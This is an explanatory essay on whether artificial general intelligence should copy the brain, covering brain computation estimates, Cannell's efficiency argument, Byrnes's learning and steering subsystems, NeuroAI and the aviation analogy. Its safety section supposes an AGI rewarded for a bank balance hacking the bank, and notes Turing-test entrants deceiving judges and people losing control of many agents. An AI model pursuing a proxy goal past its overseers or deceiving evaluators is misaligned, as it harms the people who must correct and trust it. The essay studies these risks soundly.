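# Should artificial general intelligence be modelled on the brain?

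## Three ways to use the brain as a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and researchers disagree about what engineers should learn from it. Some expect any efficient AGI to end up working much like a brain. Others look for general laws of intelligence that would apply to both neurons and silicon, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aircraft. Still others would scale up simple methods with more computation and data, and use the brain only to estimate roughly how large a system is needed.

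Investors are already funding AI companies that draw on the brain. Flourish, a start-up trying to reverse-engineer real neurons, has raised $500 million by promising AI that uses about as much power as a laptop, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). The research lab Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The lab's founders hope to make models a thousand times more data-efficient and regard the brain as "the floor, not the ceiling", in the words of TechCrunch's *This Sequoia backed lab thinks the brain is the floor*.

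Whether the brain is a good model for AGI also matters to forecasters, some of whom use it to estimate how far machines can progress. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) compares the brain, which uses about 12 watts, with Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which used 21 million. It concludes that machines far more capable than people are highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because they would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Jacob Cannell's *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of computing, argues more cautiously that if the brain is already near those limits, an AGI that matches it will have used up most of the room for improvement, so progress beyond the human level should be slower. One reader objected that hardware efficiency becomes the constraint only once a machine has algorithms as capable as the brain's.

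### Existence proof, yardstick and blueprint

These arguments use the brain in different ways, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The most modest use is as an existence proof. A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of matter obeying ordinary physics, and it is generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible. This doesn't show how to build another generally intelligent system or how long that would take.

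A more demanding use of the brain is as a yardstick for how much energy, data or computation intelligence needs. Forecasters often use the human-lifetime anchor, which estimates the computation needed to train an AGI from the computation one brain performs as a person grows up. Using this anchor requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does, but very little knowledge of how it does it.

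Using the brain as a blueprint means copying its structure or its learning methods. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) makes a clear case for doing so. Engineers can combine machine-learning components in too many ways to search them all, so it would help to consider only designs that resemble the one system already known to work. Because this argument rests on the difficulty of searching, it would hold even if many other designs for AGI existed, provided that they were hard to find.

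Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs, but not as a design to copy. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he defends the human-lifetime anchor as reasonable, though he calls his evidence for it weak. He argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence of how hard it will be to build powerful AI, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient and baffling designs even where a simple and wasteful one would do nearly as well. If a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough, brains would still look exactly as they do. The reasoning is sound, but it only removes a reason for pessimism and does not show that the simple design exists.

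One could use the brain more sparingly than Kokotajlo does, only as an existence proof. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* itself warns that computer operations per second may be the wrong measure for a nervous system. A reader who accepted that warning and saw no reason to copy neurons would not use the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs or to design it, but could still be confident that AGI is possible.

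### What "copying the brain" can mean

Blueprints come at very different levels of detail. The usual way to sort them comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. He argued, first with Tomaso Poggio in 1976 and then in a 1982 book, that a complex information-processing system needs to be described at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) restates them for AI. The computational level describes the problem the system solves: its goal, inputs and outputs. Despite its name, this level doesn't cover how the system computes. The algorithmic level describes the representations and the procedure. The implementation level describes the physical machinery or software that carries out the procedure.

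Sorting, for example, is the problem of taking a list in any order and returning the same items in alphabetical order. One procedure inserts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Either procedure could be implemented in any of the ways that *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists: as Python code on a MacBook, as C++ on a PC, or by a person with index cards. Someone copying the person with the cards might copy the hands, the procedure, or only the result.

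Anyone who copies a brain must choose how much detail to copy. Brain emulation copies the most. It means running a, cell-by-cell copy of a particular brain on a computer, in the hope that reproducing the machinery also reproduces the algorithm. Neuromorphic hardware borrows less: its designers build chips that imitate certain features of neural tissue, such as spikes, or memory placed where the computing happens. The whole-brain-architecture programme uses less detail again. Its researchers first draw a reference diagram of the brain's components and the information that flows between them, then write software for each component. A learning rule, which describes how connections between neurons change with experience, is more abstract still. An engineer could put one into a program that resembles a brain in no other respect. A designer can also take only the problem from the brain, such as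 recognising objects from two moving eyes, but this hardly uses the brain as a blueprint.

Even the top level involves a choice, which Hamrick and Mohamed illustrate with language. An engineer who wants to copy how the brain handles language must first decide what language is for. If its purpose is to structure thought, as Noam Chomsky held, one might look in the brain for something like syntax trees. Context and the speaker's intentions also matter if its purpose is communication, as Michael Tomasello and others have argued.

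Advocates of blueprints disagree about how much of the brain's detail to copy. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and colleagues favour copying roughly Marr's top two levels and treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement". They say that what works is ultimately all that matters to an engineer. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, takes the opposite view. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), he thinks it unrealistic to extract the brain's high-level processes by watching it from outside, and likens the attempt to working out a computer chip's design from five hand-picked programs running on it. His objection applies to inferring algorithms from behaviour alone, and is weaker against neuroscientists, who also record from neurons.

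Marr's levels are harder to separate when the system is a neural network. Hamrick and Mohamed applied them to the Deep Q-Network, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. In their analysis, as summarised in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the problem is to choose actions that maximise reward, the algorithm is the learning method, and the network's architecture belongs to implementation. Yet Hassabis and colleagues list architectures among the things they want from the upper two levels. Neither is mistaken, because the pattern of connections in a neural network is part of both the procedure and the machinery. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that such networks blur the line between the two lower levels. The bottom level may also be too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides it into the causal structure of the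 machinery, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings, so a faithful copy might have to include a body. The description "brain-like" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the feature and the level.

### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when the combined input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre. The signal passes to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The strengths of synapses change with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

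Papers about the brain routinely cite a figure of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women, and those data give a range of 61 to 73 billion. Every count in the second group is lower than every count in the first, and nobody has explained why. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because the other quantities in those comparisons are much less certain.

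*Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* estimates that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives input through about seven thousand synapses. Multiplying that by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of inputs each. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid counting each synapse from both sides. A reasonable working range for the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

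Neurons are slow: a spike lasts about a millisecond, so even the fastest cells fire at most several hundred times a second. The average in the cortex is far lower, perhaps one spike a second, though rates vary widely between cells. The transistors in an AI system switch several billion times a second, as Ma and Guo note in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. Yet the brain perceives, remembers, thinks and controls movement on about 20 watts. Wang (2026) adds in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that the reason for this efficiency remains unclear.

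These figures allow a crude estimate of the brain's computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. The estimate is the number of synapses, times the average firing rate, times the number of operations it takes to imitate one spike arriving at one synapse. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and one operation per spike, that is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the chemistry of the synapse takes a hundred operations per spike to imitate, it is 10¹⁶. Published figures differ at least as much. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives at least 10¹⁷, with a caution against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. The human-lifetime anchor is just as uncertain, because it multiplies these figures by the length of a childhood and early adulthood. Thirty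 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain growing up would perform anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. Physiologists can measure a person's lifetime energy use, so watts are a much firmer basis for comparison than FLOP.

### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function: *y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first such model of a neuron in 1943. Later researchers relaxed some of its rules and found that the units could then learn from data, according to *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023).

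The weights, together with constants such as *b*, are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They start at random values. In one common training method, the network predicts words hidden in a text, and the training program changes the weights until the predictions match the right answers, as Agoston (2024) explains in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, and by that count a network of a trillion parameters is still at least a hundred times smaller than a brain. The comparison is loose, because a parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed after training, whereas a synapse is a living connection whose chemistry can change its strength from one moment to the next.

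Backpropagation works out which way to change each weight in a network. The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how wrong it is. The training program then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find ∂*L*/∂*w* for every weight *w*, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, *w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* presents backpropagation as an attempt to mimic how brains adjust their synapses. This claim goes further than the evidence supports, since researchers still dispute whether neurons do anything equivalent.

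In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a way of arranging such a network. It works on sequences such as text, which the program first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols, this is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the length of a key. This operation, called attention, lets the network use information from a noun when it processes a pronoun that refers to it many sentences later. A large language model stacks dozens of layers that use attention and is first trained to predict the next token.

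### AI in December 2026

The leading AI systems are transformer-based networks, which their designers did not derive from brain anatomy. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these systems can finish tasks, chiefly in software, that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It draws on findings the evaluation group METR published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and several independent checking programs confirmed it, according to the Lean community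 blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ordinary office work has been harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Whether this amounts to AGI is disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found researchers no closer to agreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first models with a general command of language. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says a truly intelligent system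 would learn and reason better than a person despite being more compact and having read far less.

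## The case that AGI must be built like a brain

Jacob Cannell comes closest to arguing that AGI has to resemble a brain. In *Brain efficiency* he writes that if brains are near the physical limits of efficiency, AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like", because any efficient intelligence would then resemble a brain, whatever engineers set out to build. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues more modestly that the brain's learning algorithms are a likely route to AGI, and that working them out is far easier than understanding the whole brain. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, start from the view that AI lacks animals' skill at perceiving the physical world and acting in it.

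### Cannell's argument from efficiency

Cannell lists six measures of how efficient a learning machine is, and assesses the brain on five of them.

| Measure | What it counts | Cannell's verdict on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Operations per joule | Within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size |
| Space | Operations per square or cubic millimetre | Ten to a hundred times larger than the minimum, partly because it must stay cool |
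| Speed | Time taken by important learned tasks | A million times slower than a digital computer, but well suited to its energy budget |
| Circuits | Size and number of steps for basic tasks such as vision | Close to the fewest steps possible, with less certainty about size |
| Data | Observations needed to learn a good circuit | No sign of inefficiency |
| Software | How well the learned algorithms suit important tasks | Not assessed |

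Cannell starts from the fact that a computer gives off heat when it erases information or sends it along a wire. A machine with a fixed power supply can therefore move only so much information each second. Its designer can use that power to run a small, very fast memory or an enormous, slow one. Cannell argues that a learner gains more from the enormous memory, since it needs somewhere to store its experience. On this account, the brain is slow because it runs a vast number of synapses on about 10 watts, and a much faster brain of the same size would overheat.

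The need to limit the movement of information also favours merging memory with processing. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that keep most of their memory apart from their arithmetic circuits and must fetch a network's weights before using them. A synapse stores a weight and applies it on the spot, so only the outputs of neurons have to travel far. The weights outnumber those outputs by about ten thousand to one, and Cannell says this layout gives the brain a saving of the same size. He argues that no other layout scales as well, and he calls any machine that uses it "neuromorphic".

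Cannell also argues that the fastest minds would have to use circuits similar to those in the cortex. People recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of neural processing takes about ten milliseconds, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred stages. He takes this as evidence that the cortex learns circuits with nearly the fewest possible steps. He extends the result from vision to thought in general because he regards the cortex as a general-purpose learner, whose visual regions would learn to process sound if they received input from the ears.

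Cannell limits his conclusion to conventional computers, excluding exotic ones such as quantum machines. He also accepts that the brain's circuits are probably poor at tasks that evolution did not select for, such as multiplying large numbers.

This is why Cannell forecasts that progress will slow once machines match the brain. If the brain instead fell six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and AI systems doing the research might greatly shorten that time. He also counts the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect AGI sooner, since a brain near those limits can't be doing vastly more computation than a GPU. He estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in about a month on roughly a thousand 2021 GPUs, for around $1 million. The trained model would then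 run as about a thousand agents, each using a kilowatt or less.

One reader of the essay inferred that the world's electricity supply would halt an intelligence explosion at about a billion human equivalents until the machines could build more power stations. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people would have lost control long before then. He seems right even if all of Cannell's figures are correct. A ceiling on hardware efficiency limits how much thinking can be done per watt, but a billion well-coordinated agents would still be a drastic change.

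Cannell thinks his view is confirmed by deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. He describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, and argues that evolution and engineers reached similar solutions by very different processes under similar constraints. His best examples come from vision. Networks trained on natural images reliably develop filters in their first layers like those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and researchers who don't find them usually suspect an error. Some networks also develop two separate processing streams, as the visual cortex does.

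This convergence is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Cannell's. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why those filters encode natural images efficiently, so an engineer could arrive at them without studying a brain. Many of the networks that best match the cortex were also built with brain-like constraints, such as mostly local connections, which makes the resemblance less surprising. Zador and colleagues, who advocate copying the brain, complain that large language models, which are based on transformers, ignore recurrence, the feeding of a circuit's output back into itself, and suggest that this wastes energy. Transformers came to dominate AI despite this difference, so they are weak evidence that success comes from resembling the brain.

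### Does efficiency decide the design?

Kokotajlo admired the essay's estimates but called its conclusion a non sequitur. He argued that it wouldn't matter if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. Energy is cheap, and the organisations building AGI are rich.

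Cannell answered that a design needing a billion times the brain's energy would cost too much to train. Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that an AGI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese every second would also be a commercial failure, and nobody forecasts AI by studying cheese. A constraint shapes a design only when designers are close to reaching it, and Cannell's own figures suggest that they are not close to reaching the limit on energy. He put power and cooling for a brain-scale agent at about $2,000 a year and the full cost of renting its hardware at $5,000 to $20,000, which is little to pay for a capable worker.

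Cannell's better answer concerns speed. He estimates that a single GPU can do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network takes about a thousand GPUs, which together can run a thousand copies of it, each at roughly human speed. A million GPUs would run more copies, but no faster. A chip that merged memory with processing would avoid this limit. Cannell says that for the price of a thousand copies of one mind at human speed, a buyer could have a thousand different minds thinking a hundred times faster, and that competition would therefore favour such chips.

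He also told Kokotajlo that he expected this to happen in stages. He said that heat limits had already held back ordinary processors, that energy limits would do the same to GPUs, and that only neuromorphic chips could improve much further. Early AGI would be a somewhat brain-like network running on GPUs, and later AGI would move to more brain-like hardware. Kokotajlo said that he wouldn't have objected if the essay had put it that way, though he still denied that energy was a pressing constraint at the time.

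The clarification makes the claim easier to defend but much less striking. It is now a forecast about which chips will be most competitive after AGI exists, and it barely restricts how the first AGI will work. Energy use matters more when a machine must carry its own power supply. Cannell's example is a self-driving car, whose computer has perhaps 200 watts available.

Another commenter thought the word "neuromorphic" was misleading. Calling a chip brain-like because it computes inside its memory, the commenter argued, is like calling a fighter jet "birdomorphic" because it has wings. If such a chip could run TensorFlow, a common software library for neural networks, AI programmers would hardly notice the change. Cannell defended the word in his exchange with Kokotajlo, saying that these chips are necessarily brain-like because they are good at running neural networks. That describes the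 chips fairly, but in Marr's terms they resemble the brain at the level of implementation, which doesn't determine what algorithm they run.

Cannell's point about circuits with few steps does apply to the algorithm, but another reader objected that evolution could only find methods that suit slow, highly parallel hardware. If some way of processing images took far fewer operations in total but had to run a thousand of them in sequence, no animal could use it. The reader compared this to calculating a sine. A chip that must answer in two clock cycles needs a huge table of stored values, whereas one that has two hundred cycles can work out the answer with almost no memory. Cannell replied that parallel methods usually save energy even when they use more memory, because they avoid moving data around. That may well be true for most tasks, but the brain provides no evidence about methods it could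 never have run. His analysis also leaves out the step-by-step reasoning people use to devise a theory of physics, which he classes as software, so his argument doesn't cover a good part of what an AGI would have to do.

### Byrnes on the learning algorithm

Byrnes is interested in the brain's algorithm and gives little weight to the argument from hardware. In the opening post of his series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), he points out that ordinary chips can already simulate neurons. He adds that nobody would mind a server with ten thousand times the brain's volume and a thousand times its power consumption, because its electricity would cost less per hour than the local minimum wage.

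Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean code that uses the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence and can do what people do "for the same underlying reasons". Programmers might reverse-engineer those ingredients or reinvent them without looking at a brain. The code doesn't have to include spiking neurons or be conscious. Byrnes expects developers to omit whatever they can, and he uses medical cases to show that this might be a lot. Some people born without a cerebellum, for example, hold down jobs and live independently. He doesn't claim that AGI must be brain-like. He puts the chance that it will be brain-like enough for his analysis to matter at well over 50 percent, but takes seriously the alternatives of scaling up today's methods or inventing something else entirely.

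Byrnes compares the brain to a convolutional network, a program that learns to recognise images, to answer the objection that nobody understands the brain. In a talk to the research group EleutherAI, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he said that many in the audience could build such a network, but hardly anyone could make sense of its hundred million parameters after training. An adult brain is like the trained network, full of detail accumulated through experience. An engineer building AGI needs only the counterpart of the untrained program and its learning rule, and training can supply the rest.

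This works only if much of the brain begins untrained, and Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, argues that more than 90 percent of it does. His "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. These regions have evolved learning algorithms and a general wiring plan, but their adjustable parameters start out random, so their outputs are useless to the animal early in life. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is his "Steering Subsystem". It contains evolved, species-specific instructions, such as how to vomit or when to get goosebumps, and it sends reward and error signals that train the Learning Subsystem. In his account, human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar algorithms, but the human brainstem rewards things like high social status, while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn.

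The division explains why the brain processes vision twice, which can look like bad design. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a diving bird, so the mouse runs. Genes can't connect that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. Instead, a separate circuit in the brainstem, with categories fixed before birth, triggers the escape. This leaves the cortex free to learn things that genes couldn't specify in advance, such as the look of one particular tree.

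Byrnes also cites the proportions of animal brains. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87 percent of the human brain, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's, 51 percent of a chicken's and 22 percent of a frog's. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a lot of this tissue, but they don't show that the tissue starts out untrained, which is the disputed claim. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names the psychologists Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject his view, because they think the cortex has a lot of innate structure. If they are right, an engineer would have to work out that structure too, and the comparison with a convolutional network would make the task look too easy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, whose author proposed in 2016 that evolution had given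 the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex, is more sympathetic and calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis".

Even if the theory is correct, a short algorithm may be hard to discover. Programmers can build convolutional networks because somebody has already invented them. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and picks the plans it expects to bring the most reward. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out the learning part within a decade or two. The steering part might take only a few attempts, because an AGI would need just a fraction of what the hypothalamus and brainstem do, perhaps little more than curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Overall, he forecasts superintelligent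 brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could arrive sooner or later than that.

Large language models could make all this irrelevant, and Byrnes gave them more space when he revised the series in January 2026. In the 2024 version, he wrote that scaling up current models without new ideas would "probably not" produce AGI, but conceded that if existing methods were going to succeed within about five years, there would be almost no point in studying brain-like AGI. In the revision, he accuses some enthusiasts of a "massive blind spot". He says they see models pass very hard exams and forget what the models can't do, such as found a company and grow it for years to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. He argues that language models can't go far beyond what people already know because they acquire their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, whereas human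 societies developed language and science from nothing.

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams and the Lean community blog describe, is hard to reconcile with this position. No human text contained such a proof for Claude to imitate, yet Levent Alpöge produced one with the model ten months after Byrnes's revision. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct result that no person has demonstrated. The company example has held up better, because doing tasks that take an expert a week is far short of managing a company independently for years. But Byrnes's explanation implied a fairly firm barrier near the edge of human knowledge, and there doesn't seem to be one, at least in mathematics.

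### NeuroAI and the embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues call their programme NeuroAI, and it emphasises animal intelligence. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of deep learning. They argue that the circuits that control perception and movement, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, already provide adaptability and the ability to generalise from a few observations. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that works only because older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. If they are right, most of the work of building AGI would be in matching animals, and the remaining step to human intelligence would be comparatively small.

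To measure progress, they propose an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They say no system was close to passing in 2022.

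Zador and colleagues also argue that animals cope better with new situations because evolution and development lay down a foundation before learning begins. Programs that played the video game *Breakout* better than people could fail badly when someone altered a few pixels, because they had learned to connect patterns on the screen with moves, without any concept of balls or paddles. A self-driving car might likewise brake hard for an empty plastic bag. This emphasis on innate structure differs from Byrnes's view, although he could attribute many of the innate skills to the brainstem and still hold that the cortex starts untrained.

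The research plan follows evolution: teams would build artificial animals, starting with worms and flies and proceeding through fish and rodents to primates. They would test each one in a physics simulator against recordings of real behaviour. Neuroscientists already have detailed data on these species, including measurements of muscles and tendons and maps of neural wiring, which would suggest how to design the artificial animals' controllers. Proponents think that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to others may be straightforward, since evolution has often adapted the same basic skills to new environments.

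AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models reached advanced mathematics without first learning an animal's physical skills, which counts heavily against the idea that abstract reasoning depends on them. A defender of NeuroAI could answer that the models acquire those skills indirectly, from text written by people who have bodies. That is plausible, but if text is enough, engineers don't have to recreate the skills from the bottom up. Whether AGI needs these skills also depends on how it is defined. If it only has to do all of people's intellectual work, a machine could qualify without being able to climb a tree, but a machine meant to replace a plumber would need much of what Zador and colleagues describe.

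Their successors have made the claim about bodies more explicit. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that embodiment may lead to the "actual" kind. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is weak evidence that a body is necessary, because every agreed example is also made of living cells.

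Byrnes offers a counterexample in Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish writer who had lifelong quadriplegia. Nolan could still see and hear, so his case shows only that intelligence doesn't depend on skilled movement. Byrnes's broader reply is that if a body turns out to matter, developers can give an AGI a virtual one or a robot. Fellous and colleagues have little reason to object, since their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones. They require an agent that persists through time and acts on an environment that also acts on it. This makes embodiment much easier to provide and a much weaker reason to copy the brain.

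The workshop's more specific complaint is about memory. A language model learns during a long, expensive training period, and its weights then stay fixed while it is in use. Attempts to keep it learning tend to damage what it learned before. People add to their memories every day and consolidate them during sleep, with little loss of older ones. This difference is real, and the brain is a sensible place to look for a remedy, though the remedy may not have to come from there.

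The embodied Turing test is also an incomplete argument for building AGI like a brain, because it judges behaviour, and a machine could pass with nothing brain-like inside it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. A model, with or without a body, must match an animal's behaviour and also produce internal representations that a statistical test can't distinguish from recordings of the animal's brain. Neuroscientists have good reason to want this, since they use such models to explain brains, but an engineer would need another reason to prefer a system that passes over an equally capable one that fails.

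### What a brain-like AGI would want

People who worry about AI safety care whether an AGI would be like a brain because the likeness might indicate something about its motives. Cannell's conclusion is fairly reassuring. If efficiency pushes AGI towards the brain's design, he expects it to resemble a simulated human far more than most people suppose, and to need raising and educating somewhat like a child. Neuroscience and psychology would then be more useful for safety than abstract mathematics or philosophy. If brains are efficient, he writes, anyone who wants benevolent AGI should "immediately drop everything and learn how brains work".

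Byrnes enjoyed Cannell's early writing on these subjects, as he recalls in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), but he expects a brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman" motives unless somebody prevents it. He divides the brain into a learning part, which acquires knowledge and skill, and a steering part, which is the direct or indirect source of every motive. A programmer who copied the learning part would have to write a replacement for the steering part, and could reward the system for anything.

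He sorts possible drives into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be essential for a system to become intelligent. Others, including the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness, are part of human nature but aren't needed for intelligence. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans while lacking some of the usual social feelings. The last group contains drives that no animal has ever had, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance.

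Byrnes expects developers to build in the essential drives and then add whatever suits their commercial purposes. Nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy, and an AGI would work without it. He argues that harmless-sounding rewards don't solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how to write one that would reliably keep an AGI under control. A system rewarded for a growing bank balance, for example, would behave well until it became capable enough to think of borrowing the money or hacking the bank. In the 2026 revision he makes designing reward functions a research priority, alongside finding out how human social instincts work.

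Byrnes criticises Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and co-author of the NeuroAI proposal, for overlooking this. Hawkins accepts a similar division of the brain but sees little danger in AGI because he thinks a cortex has no goals of its own. In Byrnes's paraphrase, a cortex by itself is as harmless as a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex, and that the safety of the finished system depends on what developers connect to the cortex.

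On this narrow question Byrnes has the better argument. The physics of efficient computing doesn't favour kindness over the pursuit of a large bank balance, since equally efficient circuits could pursue either. A human upbringing might teach an AGI what people value, as Cannell hopes, but sociopaths have human upbringings too. The weak point in Byrnes's case is again his assumption that the cortex starts untrained. If evolution built some social understanding or concern into the cortex, an engineer who copied the cortex closely might copy part of that too.

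The disagreement affects what researchers should do now. Both men want people to study the brain, but Byrnes thinks it matters a great deal which part. In his view, work on the cortex brings AGI closer and does little to make it safe, while work on the hypothalamus and brainstem could show how to give a machine something like compassion. If he is right, researchers who followed Cannell's advice and began with the cortex could make the danger arrive sooner.

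## The case for principles over imitation

Cannell, Byrnes and the NeuroAI group disagree about which features of the brain matter, but all expect studying it to help engineers build AGI. Researchers in another AI tradition recommend looking for principles that would hold for any intelligent system, whether it ran on neurons or silicon. Their stock example is aviation. In the usual telling, inventors spent centuries copying birds and succeeded only when they gave that up and learned how wings produce lift.

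### Hayes and Ford on artificial flight

Hayes and Ford make the argument most fully in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper. Some AI researchers had adopted passing the Turing test as their long-term goal. Hayes and Ford thought this a bad goal, partly because the test gives no credit for partial success. A program that gives itself away in a tenth of what it types will almost always lose. The test also rewards deceit. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest modelled on the test, sometimes mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at human speed. A machine built to pass would have to hide everything it did better than people, which Hayes and Ford compare to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

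They then extend the comparison with flight. Copying birds made sense, they say, when nobody knew how birds flew. Flying always seemed to involve feathers and flapping, and the beak might have kept the bird stable. An inventor who knew so little might as well copy everything and then test which parts mattered.

In their account, progress came when inventors defined their goals without reference to birds. Although the Wright brothers also watched birds, they separated the problem of flight into power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and control of pitch and yaw. They solved these one at a time, using unnatural devices such as box kites and launch catapults. The resulting machines were very unlike birds and didn't fly like them. They also gave scientists something to experiment on, and the new science of aerodynamics then advanced quickly.

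The airfoil is the wing shape that produces lift as air flows past it. Hayes and Ford say that nobody discovered it in nature, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea. Once experiments with artificial wings had revealed the airfoil and theory had explained it, anyone could recognise one in a gull's wing. Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of AI, gives a similar example from 1928, when a glider pilot first climbed in a column of warm rising air. Birds had always done this, and according to Whitby many biologists believed they could because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones, an explanation that could not apply to a glider.

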